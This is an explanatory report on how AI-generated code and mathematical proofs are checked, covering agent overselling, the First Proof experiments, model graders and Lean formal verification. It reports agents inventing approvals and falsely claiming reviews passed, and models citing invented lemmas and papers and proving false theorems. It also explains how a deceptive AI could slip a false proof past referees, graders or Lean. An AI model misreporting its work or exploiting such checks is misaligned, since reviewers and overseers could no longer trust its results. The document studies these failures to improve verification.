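Transluce found overselling in 34.7% of the SWE-chat sessions and 5.7% of its own. Many cases were minor, such as an agent listing a menu link as "verified working" when it could not see the page. The share of severe cases was 1.8% in SWE-chat and 0.1% in Transluce's sessions. In some severe cases, agents invented a person's approval or said a review had passed before it finished.

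The two collections differ in their users and tasks, so the cause of the gap between them is unclear. Most of the SWE-chat sessions used Claude Opus 4.6, which is no longer a leading model. The rates count misleading statements, and the code in those sessions may have been good. But a reviewer who reads a false report that the tests passed may skip running them. Reading the log is safer than reading the summary, though Transluce found omissions hard to catch even there, because a reviewer must check the whole transcript to see that an agent never did something.

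### Faults planted on purpose

Models instructed to hide faults in code have sometimes got them past reviewers. These faults test soundness more directly than natural errors do because they are meant to deceive. The bugs in Farrag's experiment were also planted, but not designed to escape notice, so the 1.0% acceptance rate doesn't show how often the same reviewers would accept bugs from an author trying to deceive them.

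Experiments in which models are told to plant faults in code don't show how often a model would do so unasked, or whether its faults would then resemble the planted ones. Wen and colleagues found some reason to doubt that they would. A detector that reads a model's internal activity had separated good programs from bad almost perfectly when the bad ones came from a model deliberately trained to write flawed code. Wen and colleagues tried a similar detector on their own model, which had not been deliberately trained to mislead people, and it did little better than guessing.

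## Written proofs read by expert mathematicians

The only way to find an error in a written mathematical proof is to read it, unless someone rewrites the proof in a language that a program can check. Journals ask referees, who are experts in the same area, to read the proof and advise the editor whether the paper is correct and worth publishing.

An ordinary proof is a series of statements in prose and symbols, each of which should follow from earlier ones or from published results. The author leaves out steps that an expert can supply. The referee checks that the proof ends with the claimed theorem, then goes through the argument and fills in the missing steps. The referee also checks that the cited results state what the proof needs and apply to the case at hand.

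A single false step can invalidate a whole argument. This "proof" that 2 = 1 starts with two equal, nonzero numbers a and b.

1. Since a = b, a² = ab.
2. Subtract b² from both sides: a² − b² = ab − b².
3. Factorise: (a − b)(a + b) = b(a − b).
4. Divide both sides by a − b: a + b = b.
5. Since a = b, this means 2b = b, so 2 = 1.

A proof with one false step, such as a division by zero, doesn't establish its conclusion, whereas a program with one bug may still work for most inputs. The theorem may still be true, and somebody may be able to repair the step, but until then it remains unproved. Each step of a long proof therefore has to be extremely reliable. If each of 200 steps had an independent 99% chance of being right, the whole proof would be right only about 13% of the time.

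### The first batch of First Proof

In February 2026, a team of 11 mathematicians began a project called First Proof by releasing ten research problems whose solutions they had found but not published. They had already tried the problems on the best public models, including ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that these models proved only two. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, point out that for the others the models produced long, confident, well-typeset proofs that were wrong, instead of reporting that they had failed.

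The team then gave everyone a week to try the problems. On 14 February, OpenAI shared proof attempts for all ten. An unreleased model had produced them with some human help, and for some problems staff chose the best of several attempts. Six days later, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) rated five of the proofs as having a high chance of being correct, with several others still under review. The company had at first also thought its proof for problem 2 was likely to be correct, but withdrew that assessment after reading the official commentary and other mathematicians' analysis.

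Google DeepMind's system Aletheia seemed to solve six problems, although experts disagreed about one. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes a "highly concealed, fatal error" in one of Aletheia's two proofs for problem 7. Together, the two companies' systems solved perhaps eight of the ten problems.

Banerjee and Bhattacharjee sorted the public models' failures into four kinds, using comments from the mathematicians who had set the problems.

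- **Invented sources.** On problem 5, models cited lemmas that do not exist, and at least one seems to have made up an entire paper.
- **False background knowledge.** On problem 1, a model called a false claim "a fundamental result" and then reasoned correctly from it to the wrong answer.
- **A changed problem.** Problem 3 asked for a random process that met certain conditions, and the model offered a standard one that the conditions ruled out.
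- **Pieces that may not fit together.** On problem 8, the model showed how to smooth a surface near each corner, but never checked that the smoothings agreed where they overlapped.

False background knowledge can be hard to spot because there may be no citation to look up. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee also examined eight proofs by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model. All eight relied on an important claim without justifying it, but none contained a confirmed fake citation. An automated search for phrases such as "well-known", with a language model judging each hit, caught the problem in only four. In the other four, Gemini used a real theorem or a familiar calculation in a setting where it did not hold, without any such phrase. Eight proofs on three problems are too few to show how common each kind of error is.

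### The second batch

Nobody had formally graded the first batch, and some of the solutions were "nearly impossible to vet for correctness", according to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a more careful test. It used ten new problems from mathematicians' own research, each with an unpublished solution of at most eight pages. Several public models had tried the problems for up to 30 minutes each and solved none.

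The organisers tested ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three "harnesses", programs that call public models many times and have them check and improve the work. They ran all four systems themselves, with a 24-hour limit, no human help and at most twelve pages per solution. This should have produced 40 submissions, but the ProofCouncil harness returned nothing for problem 6 because of repeated server errors at OpenAI.

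About 30 referees met at Harvard in June 2026 to grade the 39 submissions, with two or three assigned to each. The submissions carried animal names, such as Ocelot and Badger, so that the referees did not know which system had written them. The four grades were essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions and reject. A mathematical mistake counted as minor if the referee would trust a competent mathematician to fix it without anybody checking the correction. The organisers then read the reports and settled on one verdict for each submission.

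| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot (UCLA) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |
| Total | 5 | 12 | 3 | 19 | $9,116 |

The first two grades counted as passes, so 17 of the 39 submissions passed. Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. ProofCouncil's proof for problem 5, about an equation with random noise, used a new approach and proved a stronger intermediate result than the human proof. Momus's poor results may be partly due to technical faults that its developers say corrupted some of its runs.

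A submission could pass even if a journal would not have accepted it as it stood. For several of the twelve that needed minor revisions, the referees' main complaint was missing citations. ProofCouncil's solution to problem 2 adapted a recent paper by the mathematician Richard Schwartz, in places line by line, without citing it. The referees passed it because the organisers had told them not to mark a correct, comprehensible proof below "minor revisions" for poor writing or citations.

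Not every passing answer resolved the whole question. In Problem 3, a set of weights adds up to 1, and each weight is picked independently with probability p. The task is to find the values of p for which the picked weights total at least p with probability at least p, whatever the weights. For example, with two weights of one half and p = 0.6, the total reaches 0.6 only if both are picked. This happens 36% of the time, which is less than 60%, so 0.6 fails. The complete answer is unknown, and the human solution covered only extremely small values of p. ProofCouncil passed by solving the problem for a different set of values, so the referees had to judge what counted as a good enough answer.

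#### How the failed proofs went wrong

All three referees noticed the most blatant failure, which was in ChatGPT's answer to problem 4. The problem asks for a proof of an inequality about maps between four-dimensional boxes. The answer credits a "Quoted Theorem" to Proposition 9.1 of a paper by Larry Guth, the mathematician who set the problem, but Guth's paper contains no such statement. The supposed theorem is essentially the problem itself, so the few easy lines that complete the proof assume the result they are meant to prove.

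Moonshot and ChatGPT both failed problem 3 by relying on two key lemmas that do not appear in the sources they cited. The referees found an explicit counterexample to one of Moonshot's lemmas, and noted that even a slightly weaker version of one of ChatGPT's lemmas would prove a form of a conjecture that is still open. The rest of ChatGPT's argument appeared correct, so a reader who trusted the citations would have seen nothing wrong.

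Momus's answer to problem 4 stated two false inequalities on its first page. A referee refuted them by scaling both boxes by a factor c, which multiplies the left side of each inequality by c⁴ and the right side by c⁵. The right side is bigger when c is large enough and the left side is bigger when c is small enough, so neither inequality can hold at every size. This check takes a minute and doesn't require following the argument.

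Problem 1 asks whether a structure with certain properties exists. One does, but Momus tried to prove that none could, and spent most of its answer checking a condition it didn't need. Anyone who knows of an example can reject such a proof without finding the faulty step. On problem 10, Momus invented a definition of the central concept and cited a paper to support it, but the paper was written before anyone had defined the concept in that setting.

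ChatGPT's answer to problem 5 contained a much subtler error. The task was to decide whether a random process can settle into more than one long-run pattern. The proof required a property, described in the answer as the "key point", to hold from every starting state. But the result it cited guarantees the property only for "almost every" state, which allows a set of exceptions with probability zero. The organisers thought a non-expert would have had trouble finding the mistake, but all three referees recommended rejection.

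At least four of the rejected submissions were openly labeled as partial, including ProofCouncil's answer to problem 4, which cost $951. Rejecting a proof with an acknowledged gap takes little expertise.

#### Careful on easy steps, vague on hard ones

Abouzaid and colleagues noticed that the systems often explained routine steps in great detail and skipped the difficult ones. Moonshot's solution to problem 9, which passed, includes a justification for the claim that (d − 1) − b = d − b − 1. ChatGPT's solution to problem 8 explains easy material at length but covers the most important step in one vague paragraph. That paragraph appeals to standard arguments that are insufficient and cites important works that are irrelevant to the claim.

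Pages of careful routine work are therefore little reason to trust the rest of a proof. Someone who checked a few random lines of ChatGPT's solution to problem 8 would mostly have picked correct ones. It is better to work out which step makes the problem hard and then check that part of the proof, which requires understanding the problem.

*Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reports two explanations for the three problems that no system solved. Johannes Schmitt of the ProofCouncil team thought some solutions lacked one unexpected idea, while others had the right structure but did not get all the details right. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, thought the unsolved problems tended to be further from the published literature.

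### The third batch and later progress

The success rates from June are out of date. In October, First Proof (2026) tested five systems on ten new problems with human proofs of up to twelve pages. ProofCouncil, now based mainly on OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra, solved nine. In June it had solved six of the nine problems it answered. GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven for $36, while ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had solved five for $117. Each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system. The two batches contained different problems, so the scores don't measure progress exactly.

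First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) reports that the referees now scored correctness, writing and attribution separately. Wrong answers could score below zero, which gave the systems a reason to submit nothing when they had no proof. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) lists the results for the other three systems. Siege, Anthropic's entry, declined five problems and solved three of the other five. MerLean, another harness, solved four problems, and Humanize, based on the open model Kimi K3, solved none.

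Siege withheld five proofs, but two of the five it submitted still fell short. Citations were also weak, even in correct work. The referees considered them adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions.

Progress has been fast outside the benchmark too. On 6 October, OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. Four days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted three withdrawn proofs and 14 that had needed repairs, which they consider normal for mathematics at this level. There are probably more faulty proofs, because few people could have read much of the collection in four days. About 42% of the results came with a complete proof that a program could check, so more than 200 depend at least partly on human readers.

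### How well the referees did

The referees in the second batch found many kinds of error, including some that took specialist knowledge to find. They also agreed to a surprising extent. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) used the referee reports to build a test for automated graders. They left out one system whose proofs contained many errors and kept only submissions on which the referees agreed, which left 13 flawed proofs and three correct ones.

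Excluding Momus, exactly 13 submissions failed, so apparently all the referees of each one wanted at least major revisions. The referees' disagreements were mostly about degree. For instance, one considered ProofCouncil's solution to problem 1 flawless, and another asked for minor revisions. ProofCouncil's solution to problem 8 led to a longer debate because it relied on a "fact" that the referees thought was probably true but could not find in the literature. They spent a lot of time looking for a proof, and the organisers finally rejected the submission.

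The referees' agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because they met in person and could ask each other to clarify mathematical points. They could also share a blind spot, as the nine language models in Kohli's experiment did. A stricter rule would at least reveal disagreements. In *RMA* (2026), the developers of another system had experts grade proofs from the first batch. They counted a proof as correct only if every assigned expert accepted it, and as inconclusive if the experts disagreed.

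The referees also had help that they would lack with a new result, because every problem already had a human solution that another expert had checked. In many of the reports, the referees compare the AI's argument with that solution. One of the referees for problem 2 was apparently Schwartz, who had set the problem and written the paper that the solutions copied. When nobody has solved a problem, a referee has no known answer to check a proof against, and may not know which step should be hard.

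#### The cost of reading

Thirty people working for two days is about 60 days of expert time, or a day and a half per submission. Peer review of a typical proof takes much longer, half a year or more according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, though much of that is presumably waiting. Williams called grading AI solutions "a painful, thankless task".

Producing proofs is far cheaper than having experts check them. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's ten submissions cost about $12 each, and GPT-6 Astra's submissions in October cost less than $4 each. Checking the results in OpenAI's October collection that lack a complete machine-checkable proof would take more than 300 days of expert time at a day and a half each, even if no proof were longer than twelve pages.

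#### The unknown false acceptance rate

Nobody knows how many of the 17 passing proofs are wrong. Assuming all 22 failed submissions really were flawed, about one of the 17 would be wrong if the referees missed one flawed proof in twenty, and five or six would be if they missed one in five. The results of the second batch fit either rate, because errors the referees missed don't appear in them.

The organisers could settle the question by taking proofs that a program has already checked, changing one step in half of the written versions, and counting how many of the altered proofs the referees accept. The second batch included no proofs altered in this way.

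Human mathematicians can miss errors even in their own proofs, which gives some reason for caution. Barkallah and colleagues collected 100 papers, posted online between 2023 and 2025, whose authors later corrected a faulty lemma or theorem. One author found that an incorrect lemma affected the main result and no longer knew whether that result was true. The collection can't be used to estimate how often referees miss errors, because it contains only errors that somebody noticed, and some of the papers may never have been refereed.

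Proofs that are correct but badly written are a particular worry, because a reader who struggles with every line is more likely to accept one without checking it. All three referees accepted Moonshot's solution to problem 6, but one described its arguments as "quite difficult to check line-by-line".

Referees have good reason to concentrate on the hard steps of a proof, because present systems tend to fail there. A deceptive AI could exploit this to get a false proof accepted, by writing the hard steps well and putting the error in a dull calculation. Scientific American reports that models already bury crucial mistakes in tedious calculations, presumably by accident. Nobody has measured how often expert referees would catch an error placed there on purpose.

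### When the experts were wrong

Experts can also reject correct work. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked physicists for 50 unpublished research calculations, most of which would take a leading expert about a day or less. Each had a known answer that would be hard to guess, such as a decimal number. The researchers then compared five AI agents' answers with the experts'. This check takes much less work than refereeing because nobody has to read the working, but it is only as reliable as the experts' answers.

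With access to the web, GPT-6 Astra answered 49 of the 50 problems correctly. The researchers had at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they consulted the experts who had supplied those problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. Each corrected solution agreed with Astra's. Other tests in the field may have similar faults. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that expert re-grading exposed broken evaluations in leading physics benchmarks.

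Rejecting a correct answer from an untrusted AI is usually safer than accepting a wrong one. But if experts sometimes reject correct answers, their disagreement with an AI is weaker evidence that the AI is wrong. When Astra and the experts initially disagreed, the experts were wrong more often than Astra. Anyone who simply trusted the experts would have rejected several correct results and kept the wrong ones.

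The mistakes were found only because Astra's answers differed from the experts'. If both had made the same error, it would have gone unnoticed, as in differential testing of code.

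## Written proofs graded by language models

Expert referees spent about a day and a half on each proof in First Proof's second batch. Model graders cost far less, and on some collections of proofs they agree with people almost as often as people agree with each other. But model graders have done much worse on harder mathematics, planted errors and false theorems.

### How a model grader works

A model grader receives a problem, a proof and marking instructions. It may also receive a reference solution (a proof known to be correct) and a marking scheme that lists the points for each part of the argument. The model writes an assessment and ends with a verdict, usually either "right" or "wrong" or a grade from 0 to 7.

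The same model can give the same proof different grades on different runs. The usual remedy is to run the model several times and take the most common grade. This removes random errors, but it can also remove a correct objection. If five runs give 7, 7, 7, 2 and 2, and the two low grades come from runs that found a false step, the final grade is still 7.

In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) had three models from different companies grade each proof and took the lowest grade, because in their experience model graders are too generous. If the three grades were far apart, each model read all three assessments and graded again. Taking the lowest grade keeps out more wrong proofs but also rejects more correct ones.

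Dividing the grading into separate checks may also help. *QED* (2026), which describes a system for proving open problems, reports that a single grader told to check everything repeatedly missed critical issues. One check can compare what was proved with the original problem, because the models writing the proofs sometimes added an assumption or proved only a special case, and presented the result as the full theorem. Every step of such a proof can be correct, so a grader that checks only the steps will pass it.

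### Agreement with people on ordinary errors

*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,062 proofs that six models wrote for 1,010 competition problems. Thirteen judges, all strong former competitors, marked the proofs right or wrong. Language models then graded 292 of the proofs. GPT-5's verdicts matched the human ones 89.3% of the time, or 90.8% with a majority vote over five runs.

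The paper compares this with a human score of 90.4%, which is how often two judges agreed when both marked the same proof. If their mistakes were independent, each judge was about 95% accurate. By the same reasoning, GPT-5 was about 94% accurate, since some of the verdicts it disagreed with were wrong. The real figures may be lower, because most disagreements between judges arose when one of them overlooked an error, and sometimes both will have overlooked the same one.

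Accuracy also doesn't distinguish between accepting wrong proofs and rejecting correct ones. About 187 of the 292 proofs were wrong, and GPT-5's verdict differed from the human one on about 31. Its false acceptance rate could be anywhere from zero, if all 31 were correct proofs that it rejected, to about 17%, if all 31 were wrong proofs that it accepted.

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) measured the two kinds separately on more advanced mathematics. Five models wrote proofs for 272 problems at late undergraduate or early graduate level, and 48 experts spent more than 1,000 hours grading the proofs. Seven models then graded the same proofs, using marking schemes that the experts had refined.

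GPT-5.2 Pro, the most reliable of the seven graders, passed 38.0% of the proofs that the experts had failed. Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8%. DeepSeek-V3 was the strictest grader of correct proofs, rejecting 12.3% of those the experts had passed, but it still passed 39.6% of the proofs they had failed.

The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs and GPT-5.2 Pro passed 74.1%. The experts had failed about one in six of the proofs that GPT-5.2 Pro passed. A proof needed at least 0.9 out of 1 to pass, so some of these had only modest gaps. A stricter marking scheme hardly changed how closely GPT-5.2 Pro's grades followed the experts'.

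### Errors chosen to deceive

The errors in both collections occurred naturally. A grader's accuracy on them is weak evidence of how well it would catch errors chosen to deceive, which a cheat can place and word to attract as little attention as possible.

In the earlier "proof" that 2 = 1, the division by zero is easy to spot because the proof divides by a − b just after stating that a = b. A more careful cheat could define c = a − b on page 2 and divide by c on page 20. They could also try many versions on a copy of the grader and submit one that passed.

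In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested graders on solutions with planted errors. They started from correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). For each new version, they picked a target grade at random and inserted subtle errors, such as an unjustified use of a lemma, to lower the solution to that grade under the marking scheme. Two human annotators checked the grades of the resulting 48 solutions.

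The study covered 20 models. Graders in the "blind" setting saw only the problem and the solution to be graded, while those in the "full" setting also received the reference solution and the marking scheme. The main measure was quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a four-point gap counts sixteen times as much as a one-point gap.

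The two annotators had an agreement score of 0.76, and their grades differed by at most one point for 85% of the solutions. No model agreed with the human grades that well. In the full setting, all 14 models in the main comparison scored below 0.70, a level that some guidelines treat as acceptable for automated marking in schools. In the blind setting, the best model scored 0.53.

Part of that drop may come from trouble assigning points rather than finding errors. A blind grader could notice a faulty lemma and still not know whether to deduct one point or three. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, where graders only judged proofs right or wrong, adding a reference solution changed GPT-5's accuracy by just 0.3 percentage points. Some smaller models in Ospanov's study, including GPT-5-mini, did worse in the full setting because they often failed to follow the reference solution and made things up.

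#### Arguing for every grade

Ospanov and colleagues also propose a grading method called MABGrader. It is named after the multi-armed bandit, a standard problem about how to divide a limited number of tries among options of unknown value.

1. The model writes a justification for every possible grade from 0 to 7.
2. The same model picks one grade and rates how fair its justification is.
3. It repeats this, returning most often to grades that have high ratings or that it has rarely tried.
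4. After a fixed number of rounds, 16 in the main results, the method settles on the grade that has done best.

The researchers compared this with a majority vote of 16 runs for four models in the full setting. The table uses the majority-vote results for ProofGrader, the strongest earlier set of grading instructions.

| Model | Kappa, majority vote | Kappa, MABGrader | Average error in points, majority vote | Average error in points, MABGrader |
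|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.66 | 0.66 | −0.71 | −0.60 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.46 | 0.63 | +1.33 | +0.34 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.41 | 0.57 | +1.89 | −0.98 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.27 | 0.35 | +2.21 | +0.20 |

The average relative gain in kappa was 26.4%, but the best of the four models did not improve. MABGrader's benefit is clearer in the last two columns, where a plus sign means that the model gave too many points. With a majority vote, three of the four models gave between 1.3 and 2.2 points too many out of seven, and scoring too high is the more dangerous error for a verifier. MABGrader removed most of this excess in two of them but made the third score too low. It needs a reference solution, so it cannot grade the first proof of a new theorem.

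The gap between these results and GPT-5's near-human score should not be attributed entirely to the planted errors. The models were different, a grade from 0 to 7 is harder to get right than a simple verdict, and kappa does not give a false acceptance rate. People created the errors to match a marking scheme and did not select them for their ability to get past a particular grader. An AI that did select errors this way would probably get more of them accepted.

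### Proofs of false theorems

Researchers have also provoked errors by asking models to prove false statements, since any such proof must be wrong.

For *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) used a model to corrupt 501 problems from 2025 competitions so that the statement to be proved was plausible but false. An International Mathematical Olympiad medallist then checked and refined them. In one problem, the task of proving that a certain polynomial has a nonreal root was changed to proving that it has none.

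GPT-5 did best of the eleven models tested, but it still returned a proof of the false statement 28.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for DeepSeek-V3.1. On problems that called for a full proof, GPT-5's rate was 20.8% if it had solved the original version and 47.2% if it had not. People who ask for help with theorems beyond a model's ability are therefore the most likely to receive a false proof.

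Models also tend to attempt whatever the user asks for. The small model Qwen3-4B offered proofs of more than half the false statements. When asked to prove the opposite of each statement, it tried in 97.7% of cases.

The best models have improved a lot since then. *Beyond Benchmarks* describes a harder test, BrokenArXiv, based on claims that recent research papers have refuted. On the August 2026 edition, GPT-6 Astra did not claim to have proved the false statement in any of its 168 responses. It identified the statement as false in 77 of them and reported in the other 91 that it could not find a proof.

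Other recent models are less reliable. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 39.8% on the October edition of this test, while a model that always said it could not prove the statement would score 66.7%. So Gemini must often have claimed a proof or changed the statement without saying so.

#### Graders that go along with the false statement

A few problems in *QEDBENCH* turned out to require proofs of false statements. One of these, in abstract algebra, led to proofs that relied on invented properties of polynomials. The experts gave 0 to proofs that treated a false statement as true, but nearly every model grader gave them 0.9 out of 1, a passing score. GPT-5.2 Pro called one argument "mathematically sound and well-structured".

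Another problem asked for a proof that a network has only one minimum spanning tree (a set of links that joins all its points with the lowest total weight) if and only if two conditions hold. One of the conditions is not necessary, and some solvers showed this with a counterexample. DeepSeek-V3 accepted the counterexample as valid but gave 0.75, a failing score, because the solver had not proved what the problem asked. Gemini 3 Pro called the solver's insight "superior to the flawed problem statement" but deducted a tenth of the marks for the same reason.

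Gonzalez and colleagues present these as examples and give no rate, but two other experiments suggest that the tendency is wider. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Gemini 3.1 Pro judged whether research claims were true or false, and it was right about 81.3% of the true claims but only 60.7% of the false ones. In *BrokenMath*, two Qwen models each chose the best of four of their own answers to the corrupted problems. This lowered their rates of false proofs by only 5.3 and 8.4 percentage points. Picking an honest answer whenever one was available would have lowered the rates far more.

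A grader that assumes the statement is true looks for reasons the proof works. Having a separate grader search for a counterexample first would be a simple precaution, though it would not help when the statement is true but the proof is wrong.

### When the prover and the grader are the same model

A model that relies on a false lemma when writing a proof is likely to accept the same lemma when grading one. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, three of four models graded their own proofs less accurately than those of other models. OpenAI's o3 judged 76.9% of its own proofs correctly, Gemini 2.5 Pro 79.4% and o4-mini 81.3%. The fourth model, Qwen3-235B, did not show this pattern.

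Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, found a similar pattern across 37 open models on puzzles, mathematics and general knowledge. Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to accept a wrong answer from themselves or from a model in the same family, but slightly less likely to accept one from a different family. These tasks had short final answers, so the result may not carry over fully to long proofs.

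Apparent favouritism in grading can have causes other than bias. *Hard2Verify* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at finding errors in its own solutions, but GPT-5 also found Gemini's errors the hardest to catch, so they may have been subtle. Gonzalez and colleagues found almost no preference for models of the same family after allowing for proof quality and each grader's strictness.

The jury in *Beyond Benchmarks* graded proofs from the 2026 USAMO, including proofs by its own members.

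| Author of the proofs | Score after human review | Score from GPT-5.4 | Score from Gemini 3.1 Pro | Score from Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 95.8% | 95.2% | 95.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4% | 74.4% | 85.7% | 80.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% | 47.0% | 66.1% | 58.9% |

Gemini and Claude both scored their own proofs 11 or 12 percentage points higher than the human reviewers did. But Gemini inflated the scores of Claude's proofs even more, which suggests general leniency more than a preference for its own work. GPT-5.4's scores almost exactly matched the human scores for all three models' proofs, and so did the jury's combined scores. However, the human scores are not an independent check, because the reviewers could read the jury's assessments and, on the two geometry problems, assumed that the jury had found every error.

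A grader from another company is a sensible precaution, but its errors are not independent of those of the model that wrote the proof. *When Does a Second Model Help?* cites a study of more than 350 models in which, on one set of tests, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Errors overlapped more among larger and more accurate models. Graders from several companies also accepted the false algebra proofs in *QEDBENCH*.

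All of this evidence concerns honest mistakes. An untrusted AI that grades proofs written by another copy of itself might also pass a false proof on purpose, and running the grader more times would not prevent that.

### What graders are good for

The main argument for using language models as graders is that they are cheap. GPT-5 graded the 292 test proofs in *The Open Proof Corpus* for $118, about 40 cents each. The open model Qwen3-235B graded them for less than $4, with an accuracy of 81.8%. At those prices, people can have every proof graded, including the many that experts would not have time to read.

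Graders can also choose among several attempts, and even a model that is poor at judging its own proofs can improve its results this way. On a set of hard competition problems, a single proof by o4-mini was correct 26% of the time. When o4-mini wrote eight proofs for each problem and chose one by comparing them in pairs, the chosen proof was correct 47% of the time.

Language models can also help human judges. Partway through the project, the judges for the corpus began receiving summaries by o4-mini that listed possible errors but gave no verdict. The judges reported that this made them faster and more accurate. Their agreement with o4-mini's own verdicts did not increase significantly, so the summaries do not seem to have swayed them.

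A cheap model can serve as a first filter. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) needed to separate right from wrong solutions before comparing their style, but considered the strongest graders too expensive to run on everything. They chose problems with known final answers and used the open model GPT-OSS-120B to check first the answer and then whether each step followed. On 200 solutions, this filter was 93.5% accurate against GPT-5.4's verdicts, after the researchers settled disagreements by hand. The known answers made the task easier, and they aren't available for most new theorems.

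Even a grader that accepts many wrong proofs can save experts a lot of reading. If 1,000 proofs arrived, 50 of them correct, and GPT-5.2 Pro graded them with the error rates it had in *QEDBENCH*, it would pass about 407 proofs and reject about four of the correct ones. Experts would have less than half as much to read, but about 361 of the remaining proofs would still be wrong, with errors the model had missed.

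## Formal proofs checked by a program

A written proof leaves out steps, so referees and model graders have to judge whether an expert could fill the gaps. A formal proof states every step in a language with exact rules, and a program checks each one. The program checks dull calculations as strictly as the main argument, and a persuasive explanation has no effect on the result.

### How a proof assistant works

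People and AI systems write formal proofs in software called a proof assistant. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes Lean as the most popular one among mathematicians. Others include Isabelle, HOL Light and Rocq, which was called Coq until 2025. This is a complete theorem in Lean:

```lean
theorem use_rule (P Q : Prop) (h : P → Q) (p : P) : Q := h p
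```

Here P and Q can be any two statements. The theorem assumes h, a proof that P implies Q, and p, a proof of P. The `Q` just before `:=` is the conclusion, and `h p` is the proof. In Lean, a proof that P implies Q is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q, and `h p` means h applied to p.

Every expression in Lean has a type. The type of the number 7 is "natural number", and the type of a proof is the statement it proves. The kernel, the small component that ultimately accepts or rejects each proof, checks the theorem by working out the type of `h p`. It confirms that `h` takes a proof of P, that `p` is one, and that the result is a proof of Q. If the author had written `h h`, the kernel would reject it, because `h` is not a proof of P. A proof of a famous theorem is the same kind of expression with far more parts.

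For a long proof, people write short instructions instead of the full expression, which is called a proof term. Parts of Lean outside the kernel then work out the details and assemble the proof term. That software is large, but a mistake in it does no harm as long as the kernel rejects the faulty proof term.

People expected proof assistants to be very nearly sound mainly because only the kernel, the part that checks each proof step, has to be right. Experts can read it closely, and anyone who doubts it can write another. Mathematicians also understand the underlying logic well. Hales cites a 1997 result that a version of this logic translates into standard set theory with some extra assumptions about very large infinite sets, so a contradiction in that version would also give a contradiction in set theory with those assumptions.

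A fault in a kernel can make every statement provable. Lean has a built-in statement called `False`, which should have no proof. Any statement follows from `False`, so someone who gets a proof of it accepted can also "prove" the Riemann hypothesis, or its negation, in one more line. A gap in a test suite, by contrast, usually lets through only some wrong programs.

### Comparator and independent kernels

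A Lean file can contain programs that run while Lean reads it. Mathematicians use them to define notation and automate routine arguments. A cheat could use them to tamper with Lean itself, or to change what the word `theorem` does so that the text on the screen no longer matches what Lean checks.

In May 2025, Rute (2025) raised this problem on Lean's discussion forum after the official tools missed an exploit that involved no kernel fault. Rute warned that AI trained by reinforcement learning could easily find such exploits and learn to use them repeatedly, and asked for an officially supported tool to stop them.

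Lean's developers now recommend a tool called Comparator for proofs that may be dishonest. It works in five steps.

1. Someone trustworthy writes the statement of the theorem in one file.
2. The untrusted author supplies a second file with the proof. Lean processes it in a sandbox, which limits what the file's programs can do to the rest of the computer.
3. Lean exports the resulting statement and proof term as plain data that contains nothing to run.
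4. Comparator checks that the exported statement matches the trusted one, and that the proof assumes no axioms beyond those allowed.
5. A kernel running separately from the untrusted file checks the exported proof.

Other kernels can repeat the last step. The best known is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in a different programming language from the official kernel's. A June presentation by Lean (2026) lists several more and gives the reason for having them, which is that when two kernels disagree about a proof, at least one has a bug.

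### The record in ordinary use

Writing formal proofs used to be very slow. Hales, who led the effort to formalise a proof of the Kepler conjecture about packing spheres, estimates that the work took about 20 person-years and produced some 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had generated in 11 days. Four days later, OpenAI published a Lean proof with its Navier–Stokes result.

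In December, OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by finding a space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. Lean accepted the proof of that one counterexample. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) points out that the six accompanying papers make claims beyond that counterexample, such as that infinitely many such spaces exist.

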